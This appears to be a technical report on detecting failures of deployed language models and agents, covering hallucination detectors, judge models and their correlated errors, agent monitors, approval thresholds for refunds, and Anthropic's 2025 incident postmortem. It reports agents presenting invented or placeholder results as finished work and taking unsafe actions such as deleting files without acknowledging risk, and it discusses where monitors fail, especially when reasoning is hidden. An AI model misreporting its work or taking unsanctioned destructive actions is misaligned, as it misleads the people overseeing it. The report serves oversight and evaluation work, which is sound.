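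Rewording a question can reveal some errors that repeating it can't. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that a model corrects when someone rewords the question from those that recur whatever the wording. It calls the recurring ones "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the term.

At the one cent per request assumed earlier, taking ten extra samples for each of the insurer's 720,000 monthly answers would add $72,000 to a bill of $7,200. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a sampling scheme that needs 41% fewer samples on average, which would reduce the added cost to about $42,000. The samples can run in parallel, so the customer waits for the slowest one and then for the grouping. Long answers need more work. Farquhar and colleagues split them into separate claims, write questions that each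 claim would answer, and sample three answers to every question. An answer with five claims and two questions per claim takes 30 extra samples.

Tan and colleagues detected consistent errors better by using a second model. They trained a small classifier on the internal signals of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed answers from a smaller Qwen model. This classifier scored 0.87 on Qwen's consistent errors in science questions, compared with 0.83 for one trained on Qwen's own internal signals. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a similar design to check answers against passages. A firm without access to a rented model's internal signals can therefore run that model's answers through a model of its own and use the signals from there, though it needs labelled examples to train the classifier.

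### Judge models

A judge model needs no training. The insurer gives it the question, the retrieved passages, the answer and grading instructions, and it returns a verdict, often with a reason.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested three fairly recent models, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judges. They changed one fact in a set of passages, such as a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had the same three models answer questions from the altered text. Each judge then compared the answers with the original passages. The judges caught between 78% and 91% of the planted errors, depending on which model judged and which one answered. That share fell to 67% when an answer contained both the true and the false figure. The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the planted error. People reviewed 25 of these flags and found no false alarms, as most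 of the answers contained some other mistake.

Judges look weaker on errors that arise naturally. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, compared detectors on RAGTruth and on TRIVIA+, a new collection with much longer documents. The table gives their recall figures and the false-alarm rates calculated from their published precision and accuracy. SelfCheckGPT is a sampling method that checks whether an answer contradicts three other samples.

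| Detector | Recall, TRIVIA+ | False alarms, TRIVIA+ | Recall, RAGTruth | False alarms, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 23% | 92% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 82% | 29% | 86% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a detector | 77% | 30% | 70% | 9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But at the TRIVIA+ rates, an insurer that blocked every answer the judge flagged would withhold about 300 answers an hour, only 16 of them wrong. The insurer would need a milder response to a flag, such as regenerating the answer or adding a link to the policy text.

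One judge call is usually much cheaper than ten samples, but judges differ widely in price. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The 5,003 test cases included chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies that people had graded. One decision model, Jev, graded all of them for $0.063 in 29 seconds. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much and took 14 minutes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much and took 16 minutes. At those rates, one verdict on each of the insurer's monthly answers would cost roughly $9 with Jev, $260 with Luna and $2,900 with Gemini, or more if the insurer's prompts are longer than those in the study. Judging by the run times, Jev probably takes about a fifth of a second per request and the LLM judges several seconds,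 which is too long to delay a typed answer while it is checked.

The cheaper judges lost little accuracy. Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another four. On two sets of yes-or-no criteria, every judge was right only 70–81% of the time. Published delays for other detectors are harder to compare. In *Grounding Probes*, for instance, one rival was timed on an old gaming graphics card and most of the others on a data-centre chip.

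Some LLM judges are known to favor longer answers, or the first of two. These biases matter less when a judge grades one answer against a document. Omissions are a more serious problem for an insurer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that judges miss what AI-written clinical notes leave out. If an answer correctly says that a policy pays for rentals but omits the 30-day limit, it contains no false statement for a judge to find. The insurer can help judges catch omissions by listing the points that an answer on each topic must include.

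A judge also needs something to check the answer against. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers too readily. But judges given a reference don't always follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade against them. The judges became much less reliable, because they often relied on what they had learned in training instead. An insurer whose policy has an unusual exclusion could have the same problem, because the judge may grade the answer against what such policies normally say.

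Sometimes the evidence needed to check an answer is missing. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a deployed system for maintaining documentation, a panel of three judges could not verify 813 of 1,121 statements. If an insurer's judge can answer only "right" or "wrong", it has to guess when evidence is missing, so the insurer should allow a third verdict for these cases and count how often it occurs.

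### Whether judges share the model's errors

Many firms use a judge from a different provider, assuming it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

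Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, by about two percentage points. Agreement rose more with accuracy, by five or six points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and two accurate models from different companies still shared many errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it were marked as correct.

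Current models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each model judged 91–93% of 400 pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across six leading models, the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40).

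A short calculation shows how much this weakens a second judge. Suppose that two judges each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss the same wrong answer is

$$0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8$$

If two judges each miss 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will miss 4%. At a correlation of 0.56 they would both miss 13%, so the second judge would catch only about a third of the errors the first missed. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. At that correlation both judges would miss about 5% if the small judge were as good at spotting errors as the leading one, but it usually isn't. Adding five open-weight judges to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the GPT, Claude and Grok judges reached 93.3% on their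 own.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap in errors between very different types of judge. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may come from faults in the human grades or from conventions that the graders never wrote down. The same applies to Hossain and colleagues' preference labels, since people can reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better.

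Tan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a Qwen model consistently got wrong. But Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, which allow many different wrong answers, and included questions that Llama answered correctly. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Both results can therefore be true, and a different model can still catch many of the first model's errors.

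There is less evidence that a judge is lenient towards its own model family when it has documents or reference answers to check against. Selvam and Ghosh had all three judges grade the same answers and found that a judge's recall on its own model's errors was only half a point lower, a difference well within chance. *User as Code* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat 7,700 of a Gemini judge's gradings of Gemini-based systems, and the two judges agreed almost completely on one of the two benchmarks. In *Mind the Gap*, a judge from the same family as the system found 164 errors and the outside panel found 57, though the same-family judge also accepted more statements. *EngTrace* found no sign of favouritism either, but its judges accepted 90–97% of the incorrect steps from most models.

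A firm should therefore choose the judge that catches the largest share of the firm's own known errors, and treat a different provider as a secondary advantage. A different provider also helps because, if the assistant and the judge run on the same provider's servers, one unannounced change can affect both, and the judge may stop catching errors just as the assistant starts making more.

### Safety classifiers

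Running a safety classifier on the insurer's own server also offers protection from silent changes. The classifier checks for harmful content such as threats, encouragement of self-harm or leaked personal data, but not whether the answer about the rental is right. Unlike the provider's filters, it applies the insurer's own policy and records every decision.

Ready-made models can fail badly at judging chatbot answers. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open-weight models as judges of the psychological safety of chatbot conversations, and six failed. Llama 3.1 8B returned a readable verdict on only 22% of cases, and two others did so on 47% and 56%. Three more returned readable verdicts but gave nearly everything a high score, catching only 0% to 2% of the unsafe replies. Their scores on a monitoring dashboard would have made the chatbot look very safe.

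These were general-purpose models with complicated instructions, so a classifier trained for safety, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, may do much better. Granite Guardian scored 76.5% on the grounding benchmarks in *HalluGuard*. A deployer can guard against silent failure by regularly sending its classifier a few dozen replies known to be unsafe and checking that the classifier flags them.

### Measuring a detector on the deployer's own cases

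By testing an LLM judge on a few hundred labelled answers, a firm can learn what kinds of mistakes the judge makes as well as how often it makes them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people who graded the same answers to legal questions. The judge and the people agreed on 88% of answers. The judge caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were incomplete. A firm that saw this pattern could relax its grading instructions and test the judge again.

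Finding enough wrong answers is harder. If 2% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 contains about six errors, too few to estimate recall well. If the judge catches 80 of 100 known errors, the 95% interval for its recall is 72% to 88%. Finding 100 errors by random review would mean reading about 5,000 answers, which would take 250 hours at three minutes each. The insurer can add errors from complaints and from claims that went wrong, but these leave out errors that customers didn't notice. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

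People make labelling mistakes too, especially with long documents. For TRIVIA+, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Using another model to label the answers is cheaper but can greatly overstate a detector's performance. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels with a model's, one judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.69 to 0.93 even though its verdicts hadn't changed.

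Detectors can also lose accuracy when a different model writes the answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on flawed answers from GPT-4o and on new flawed answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to 200 of the same questions. All seven did worse on Claude's answers, by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40 on one type of error, even though an automatic check rated the two sets equally subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed largely the same. A benchmark can therefore help an insurer choose a judge, but the insurer has to do its own test of the judge's recall and repeat it whenever it changes the assistant's model.

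Detectors also do worse on long documents. F1 for every detector that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on source texts longer than 5,000 characters than on texts under 1,000. Many insurance policies are much longer than 5,000 characters. Detectors can also do well on the type of data they were trained on but worse on other types, as *RAGognizer* (2026) reports for the ready-made detector LettuceDetect. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on errors that a model had been told to make, but only 0.66–0.67 on natural errors.

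### Which errors a firm can catch in time

| Wrong answer | Best check before the customer reads it |
|---|---|
| Promises cover that the customer's record excludes | Business rule |
| States a limit that the retrieved passage contradicts | Grounding check, or a judge with the passage |
| Differs from one attempt to the next | Repeated sampling |
| Leaves out an exclusion | Judge with a list of required points |
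| Repeats an outdated document | Rule that checks the document's date |
| Misreads a clause in a way that the judge also accepts | None of these |

Only the first and fifth of these checks are close to certain, because the insurer can verify the answer in its own records. The others catch some of the errors, and the share depends on the wording, the document and the model. Errors in the last row become apparent only once the outcome is known, for instance when an adjuster refuses to pay for the rental.

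*K-FinHallu* (2026) is one of the few studies of errors in a live service. Reviewers checked 2,265 answers from a Korean financial chatbot that worked from retrieved documents, and flagged 960 as faulty. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed that 224 contained made-up or unsupported content. If the other flagged answers were similar, about 22% of all answers contained such content. The reviewers also counted outdated source documents as a fault, which a grounding check would miss.

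The benchmarks don't measure what share of an insurer's own answers is wrong, and the proportion of its alarms that are false depends on that share. Most of them score saved answers, so they also don't measure how long a check takes at the busiest hour, or whether an employee who receives 98 false alarms an hour still reads the next one carefully. Some exclude awkward cases. Li and colleagues, for example, left out answers in which the model declined to respond, although refusing an ordinary question is a failure for an insurance assistant.

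The insurer can match each settled claim to the saved conversation by policy number and use the outcome to label the model's answer right or wrong, which gives it labels that no benchmark has. These labels mainly cover customers who went on to claim, so the insurer also has to send an adjuster a random sample of the answers that denied cover, to check against the policy.

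## Tests of methods that detect failures in agents

An agent can do harm directly, because its tool calls move money, change records and send messages, whereas a wrong answer about a rental car does harm only if the customer relies on it. But the deployer also has more evidence about an agent than about plain answers, because tool calls usually pass through its own systems and the results stay in its databases.

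Suppose an online shop uses an agent to issue refunds. A customer returns a $60 jacket for which the shop has already refunded $20 because of a broken zip, so it owes her $40. The agent looks up the order, reads the payment history and the returns policy, calls the refund tool, emails the customer and closes the case. If it overlooks the earlier refund, it pays her $60, emails her that $60 is on its way and closes the case as usual. Every later step is consistent with the mistake, so the end of the trace looks like that of a successful run.

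### How one mistake leads to others

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on software repair, work in a computer terminal, and biological data analysis. In software repair, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If every step had a 3% chance of being wrong, only 43% of 28-step runs, the average length for the software tasks, would be free of mistakes. Wrong steps probably cluster partly because agents make many unrelated mistakes on difficult tasks, so the figures may overstate how often one error causes the next.

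After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. They recovered far more often in software repair (72%) than in terminal work (19%). Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback, since an agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong. They call these comparisons directional and still list some analyses in their preprint as pending. A shop can give agents similar feedback with little effort by writing tools that return informative errors. If the refund tool returns the error "Only $40 of this order is refundable," the agent has a chance to correct itself.

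### Checks before, during and after the refund

The best time to stop the $60 refund is between the agent's request and the payment. At that point, ordinary code can check that

$$\text{refund} \le \text{amount paid} - \text{earlier refunds}$$

and reject anything above $40. It can also check that the order belongs to this customer, the return period is still open, and the money goes back to the original card. Such rules are more dependable for actions than for answers, because a tool call has named fields and the software doesn't have to extract a claim from free text.

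Rules won't help if the customer bought two jackets at the same price and the agent refunds the wrong one. A judge model could compare the request with the conversation before the payment goes out. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an earlier system, InferAct, which looks for actions that may not match the user's intent and corrects them before they run. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) introduces ToolPulse, which has checkpoints before and after each tool call. ToolPulse mainly helps agents recover when they use tools badly, so success at that wouldn't show how many wrong payments it would stop.

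While the agent runs, the monitoring layer can count steps and failed tool calls and compare the agent's statements with what the tools returned. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failures, along with regular expert review of sampled traces. These alerts can catch an agent stuck in a loop but would miss one that wrongly refunds $60 in the usual number of steps.

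After the run, the shop can compare each refund with the item that arrived at the warehouse, and each email with the payment ledger. It will discover the wrong jacket when someone scans the parcel, which is too late to prevent the refund. But these comparisons give the shop ground truth for measuring its earlier checks. The insurer in the previous sections often lacked such ground truth.

### Which actions wait for approval

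A person could approve every tool call, but then the agent would save little work. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, offers a framework for deciding where strong controls are worth their cost. It considers three factors:

- Stakes are how serious a failure would be. They are high if the agent handles sensitive personal or financial data, or can create legal liability through what it writes.
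- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the action. The framework lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses and combines tools freely and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed workflow.

The framework puts every financial transaction in the irreversible group, from a $5 refund to a $5,000 one. To separate them, the shop can compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a refund is wrong despite passing the automatic checks, *q* the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer catches, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the amount at risk. A review is worthwhile if *pqL* is greater than *c*, or

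$$L > \frac{c}{pq}$$

If 1% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of them and each review costs $2, the threshold is $250. The shop might then set these controls:

| Action | Stakes | Can the shop undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Personal data | Nothing to undo | Access to this customer's orders only |
| Draft an email | Low | Yes | None until the agent sends it |
| Refund up to $250 to the original card | Moderate | Rarely | Automatic checks |
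| Refund more than $250, or pay a new account | High | Rarely | A person approves |
| Admit fault or promise compensation in an email | Possible legal liability | No | A person approves |
| Delete a customer's record | High | No | The agent has no tool for this |

The threshold doesn't protect against small, repeated errors. If an unannounced model change made the agent overpay 500 customers a day by $20 each, the shop would lose $10,000 a day without any refund reaching $250. The shop also needs a daily limit that pauses the agent. It could also hold all refunds in a queue for an hour, which makes them reversible for that hour and gives slower checks time to finish.

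The agent's affordances matter if the shop later extends it. With persistent memory, a false note that a customer always gets a full refund could affect her next five returns, and checking each run separately might not reveal the pattern. The Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before actions, during execution and across steps. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor can send people more alerts than they can handle.

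### Finding the faulty step afterwards

When an agent mishandles a refund, an engineer has to find the step that caused the error. Researchers have tested whether a judge model can identify that step from the agent's trace.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. In each failure they marked the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

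With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random. On one part of the dataset, the best step-finding method scored 25.5% when the judge knew the correct final answer but only 15.3% when it didn't, and deployers usually don't have that answer. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. The judge was more useful for finding patterns across many failures. On the system with the most logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified which agent most often made the decisive error. A shop could use the same approach to learn that most failures start with the policy lookup, even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

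Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, asked models to find every error in a trace and name its type. Four annotators with software experience had labelled 841 errors in 148 traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 11% overall, with 18% on information searches and 5% on programming tasks. The programming traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to read. But the researchers gave the programming agent extra restrictions to provoke errors. About 42% of all the errors were faulty formatting or ignored instructions, and many of these had little effect, so a model could miss many of them and still be useful to a firm.

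Microsoft Research's AgentRx gives the judge model a log of constraint violations as well as the trace. It first turns the tool descriptions and any written company policy into constraints, then adds more based on what has happened in the run. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion to check. For the refund agent, the guard might be that the step calls the refund tool, and the assertion might be that the refund is no more than the customer is still owed. AgentRx checks the trace step by step and logs each violation with its evidence. The judge then identifies the first failure from which the agent didn't recover.

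Microsoft's March 2026 blog post, *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, reported a gain of 23.6 percentage points over simple prompting on 115 failed traces. The current paper, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), covers 170 traces and reports smaller gains over a plain GPT-5 judge. Annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each trace. Three people independently labelled a sample of 30, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

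*FALAT* (2026) reports similar gains on Who&When for a later method, which searches a trace by following the dependencies between steps. The table shows how often each approach identified the exact step.

| Failed traces | Number | Plain judge | Specialised method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (Barke and colleagues) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 12.8 |
| Cloud incidents (Barke and colleagues) | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 2.3 |
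| Web and file tasks (Barke and colleagues) | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 3.8 |
| Mixed tasks (Barke and colleagues) | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 9.6 |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems (*FALAT*) | 126 | 38.8% | 46.0% | 7.2 |
| Who&When, hand-built system (*FALAT*) | 58 | 18.9% | 29.1% | 10.2 |

Across all 170 AgentRx traces, the gain averages about seven points, from 49% to 56%. Even this may overstate the gain, because the figures use the best of several configurations for each type of task. The cloud incidents were easy for both approaches because half of them had three steps or fewer. The retail traces are closest to the refund agent's work. In a third of those failures, the agent lacked information it needed from the customer, and AgentRx with its full checklist never identified this cause correctly. The cheaper version of AgentRx costs $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the plain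 judge. The shop can afford that if it checks only known failures.

*ReCast* (2026) trains a model to represent each step in a way that separates causes from consequences. It scored 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of Who&When, and 84.1% on a newer collection, AFTraj-2K, about 30 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna reading the trace step by step. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering irrelevant details out of the trace improved GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6%. But a method that works on one type of agent can fail on another. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that AgentRx named the right step in only 8% of traces from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks averaging 60 steps. The study's own method had the best overall average, but it was only 34%.

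Stronger models also often fail to locate an agent's first mistake. Rahman and colleagues built Traverse, a set of 1,423 successful and failed runs in which two people independently marked the first mistake and a third settled disagreements. The best of six leading judges found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 found it in 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%, which would shorten an engineer's search.

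### How much a simple rule explains

Some of these methods' reported accuracy has little to do with understanding traces. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always attributes the failure to the last step. On three sets of airline and retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every other method they tested.

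The rule works because of how the researchers label failures. Many agents fail by giving up, as when the refund agent hands the customer to a colleague although it could have paid her. No single step made success impossible, so by convention the researchers label the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 11%. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance.

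The Who&When results are more convincing. Always choosing the first step is right 16% of the time on the automatically generated systems, and always choosing the last step is right 12% of the time on the hand-built system. *FALAT* and *ReCast* score well above both. A firm that buys a diagnostic tool should run the same comparison on its own traces, because a vendor could report 90% accuracy on runs where the agent usually gives up at the end, and always choosing the last step would also score well on those runs.

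### Recognising that a run failed

A monitor that only has to tell failed runs from successful ones has an easier task, and the published scores are much higher. Three-quarters of the terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' tests had failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have reached an F1 score of 86%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88%. On the software runs, where about half had failed, the best judge scored 70%, and flagging every run would have scored 68%.

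On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures but also flagged 55% of the successful runs. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32% of the failures and flagged 17% of the successful runs. The false-alarm rates of 55% and 17% are calculated from the published precision and recall. Neither model is accurate enough to be the only check on which refunds go through.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for silent failures, in which the agent stops early without an error and replies politely. A score based on the agent's internal signals reached a ROC AUC of 0.787. Using the number of steps as the score gave 0.716, and comparing the transcript's meaning with that of successful runs gave 0.551. A small open-weight judge scored 0.433, slightly worse than guessing, and called 99% of runs failures. A stronger judge might do better, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a study by Advani (2026) in which none of five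 judges with five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65 on a related benchmark.

A firm that rents a closed model can count steps but can't read internal signals. This restriction matters a lot on the retail tasks, where the step count scored only 0.585 and the internal signals scored 0.794. The firm could pass its traces through an open-weight model of its own and read that model's signals, as Tan and colleagues did with written answers. But Naagarajan and Streif used the agent's own signals, so their result doesn't show that the substitute would work.

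Even the internal signals would produce mostly false alarms in a reliable service. If the monitor flagged 10% of successful runs, about a quarter of its alerts would point to actual failures when 5% of runs failed, and 6% would when 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people review first.

These tests are also simpler than real customer service. The agent was a model with 8 billion parameters that failed 596 of 660 runs, and another model played the customer. When a smaller open model replaced GPT-4o as the customer, the text-based monitor's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the agent's model was the same. A shop can't assume that a monitor tested on simulated customers will work with its real customers.

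### Stopping a run in time

Diagnosis can use the whole trace, but a monitor that stops a run has only the trace up to that point. In what *AgentForesight* (2026) calls online auditing, an auditor decides after each step whether the agent may continue, using only what has happened so far.

In an experiment in *Last Step Matters* (2026), the open model GLM-5.1 monitored an older version, GLM-4.7, as it searched the web for answers. Halfway through a run, the monitor's ROC AUC for predicting failure was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own stated confidence. The monitor could detect patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. *Last Step Matters* presents this as an illustration, with one monitor and one set of tasks. The halfway point is also known only after a run ends, so someone using the monitor during a run would not know how much to trust its score.

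*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) summarises several other early-warning systems that aim to reduce computing costs. One system uses 13–26% fewer steps by stopping runs that look hopeless. Another saves 14.6–20.4% of tokens while wrongly stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. These savings don't show whether a monitor can prevent a bad payment. If an agent issues a bad refund at the fourth of six steps, a warning at the fifth still saves tokens but comes too late to prevent the payment.

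The same paper discusses how much of these monitors' accuracy comes from recognising difficult tasks. A monitor could score well by flagging every refund that involves two orders, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. To check for this, the paper proposes comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. A monitor that only recognises difficult cases is still useful to the shop because it can send them to a person at the start, but it can't identify which of two similar refunds is about to go wrong.

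Until there is better evidence, the shop should rely on the checks attached to the refund tool and treat a prediction of failure as a reason to ask for approval. A false alarm then leads to a review instead of a cancelled refund.

### When the reasoning is hidden

An agent often writes down what it intends to do before acting, and a monitor that can read this plan can compare it with the action. In one error from *TRAIL*, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. A monitor with access only to the action would see a harmless print command and might not realise that the search never happened.

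A firm that rents GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 sees at most a summary of the model's reasoning, so it can't make this comparison properly. It also can't count on OpenAI's asynchronous monitoring of Astra to stop a bad payment in time. If the shop's agent pays $60 instead of $40, its reasoning might show whether it missed the earlier refund or misread the policy. Without that reasoning, an engineer has to change one tool result at a time and replay the run to find the cause.

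Monitoring is probably harder when a model's reasoning is hidden than the published tests suggest. The traces in Traverse include the agent's thoughts as well as its actions and their results, and Rahman and colleagues left out runs in which an action had no recorded thought. Their judges found the first mistake in less than a third of long runs, even though they had more to read than a judge of Astra's traces would.

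Readable reasoning would not reveal every failure, though. In the software runs, the agents' reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting files to free disk space, and in 97% of them the agent acknowledged no risk. A monitor that searched the reasoning for signs of concern would have missed nearly all of these actions.

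A monitor can often detect failures from an agent's actions, without seeing its reasoning. Anyone who sees the request to delete the only copy of an experiment can judge the danger without knowing why the agent made it. The monitor does need context, because a search for suspicious patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The refund rule needs only the amount and the ledger, and AgentRx's constraints can check tool results without the agent's hidden reasoning. *StopLoss* (2026) predicts failure from short sequences of actions and results, without access to the model's internals. It contrasts this with AgentStop, which uses signals such as log probabilities that Astra doesn't return. Failures are harder to detect from actions when the agent misunderstands the customer and carries out the wrong task correctly, as with the two jackets.

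### What the agent reports about its own work

The agent's final message is the easiest evidence to collect, but a refund can be wrong even if a shop's agent reports that it checked everything. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. Some agents also presented invented results or placeholder work as finished, most often on open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check.

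*Last Step Matters* found that the agent's stated confidence at the end of a run predicted success better than the outside monitor did (ROC AUC 0.933 versus 0.806). An agent that reports low confidence may therefore deserve a review, at least on questions like those in the test. High confidence is less useful in the refund example, because overlooking the earlier $20 would not lower the agent's confidence in its sum.

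The shop should therefore confirm success from records that the agent didn't write. If the ledger shows payments of $20 and $60 for a $60 jacket, the refund was wrong, whatever the email to the customer says.

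## What incident reports show about detection

Incident reports can show how long a real failure goes unnoticed and who eventually notices it, whereas researchers running controlled tests already know which models have changed and which answers or agent runs have failed. Detection time here runs from the start of a fault until the responsible company recognises it, and repair time runs from the start of the fault until it is fixed.

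### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late August, when their growing number led it to investigate. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), engineers found three separate faults, all in the infrastructure that serves the models. Pinning a model version would therefore not have helped.

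The earliest fault was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so after a request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. Some users therefore got many poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

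The share was much lower on other clouds. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and was less than 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but the fix took until 16 September to reach all of its own platform and Google's cloud, and two more days to reach Amazon's.

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose their accuracy was 80% instead of the normal 90%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an insurer would need to run about 2.2 million prompts before the change and another 2.2 million after it to detect the fall. At one cent per prompt, each run would cost $22,000. Repeating the same prompts would reduce the number, but the insurer would still need hundreds of thousands. With 16% of requests misrouted, accuracy falls by 1.6 points and each run needs about 5,900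 prompts, which cost $59, but the insurer would have to do the second run close to the peak.

The insurer's live traffic would not have helped much either. Eight of its 1,000 requests an hour would have gone to a wrong server, adding about one wrong answer to the 100 expected at 90% accuracy. Collecting 2.2 million answers would have taken three months, about twice as long as the fault lasted.

### Stray characters and missing tokens

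The fault that corrupted output was far easier to detect. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answers, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September. It did not affect customers who used the models through Amazon or Google.

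An insurer could catch stray characters with a few lines of code that look for letters from a script the customer didn't use, without knowing the correct answer to any question. Anthropic gave no rate for this fault, but if it corrupted one answer in 10,000, the insurer would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one within 30,000 requests, or 30 hours. Normal replies to English-speaking customers almost never contain Thai, so even two or three flags would be good evidence of a fault. At one in 10,000, corrupted answers would have been 80 times rarer than misrouted requests, but the insurer could have found them in a day or two because it could recognise each one individually. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process only afterwards.

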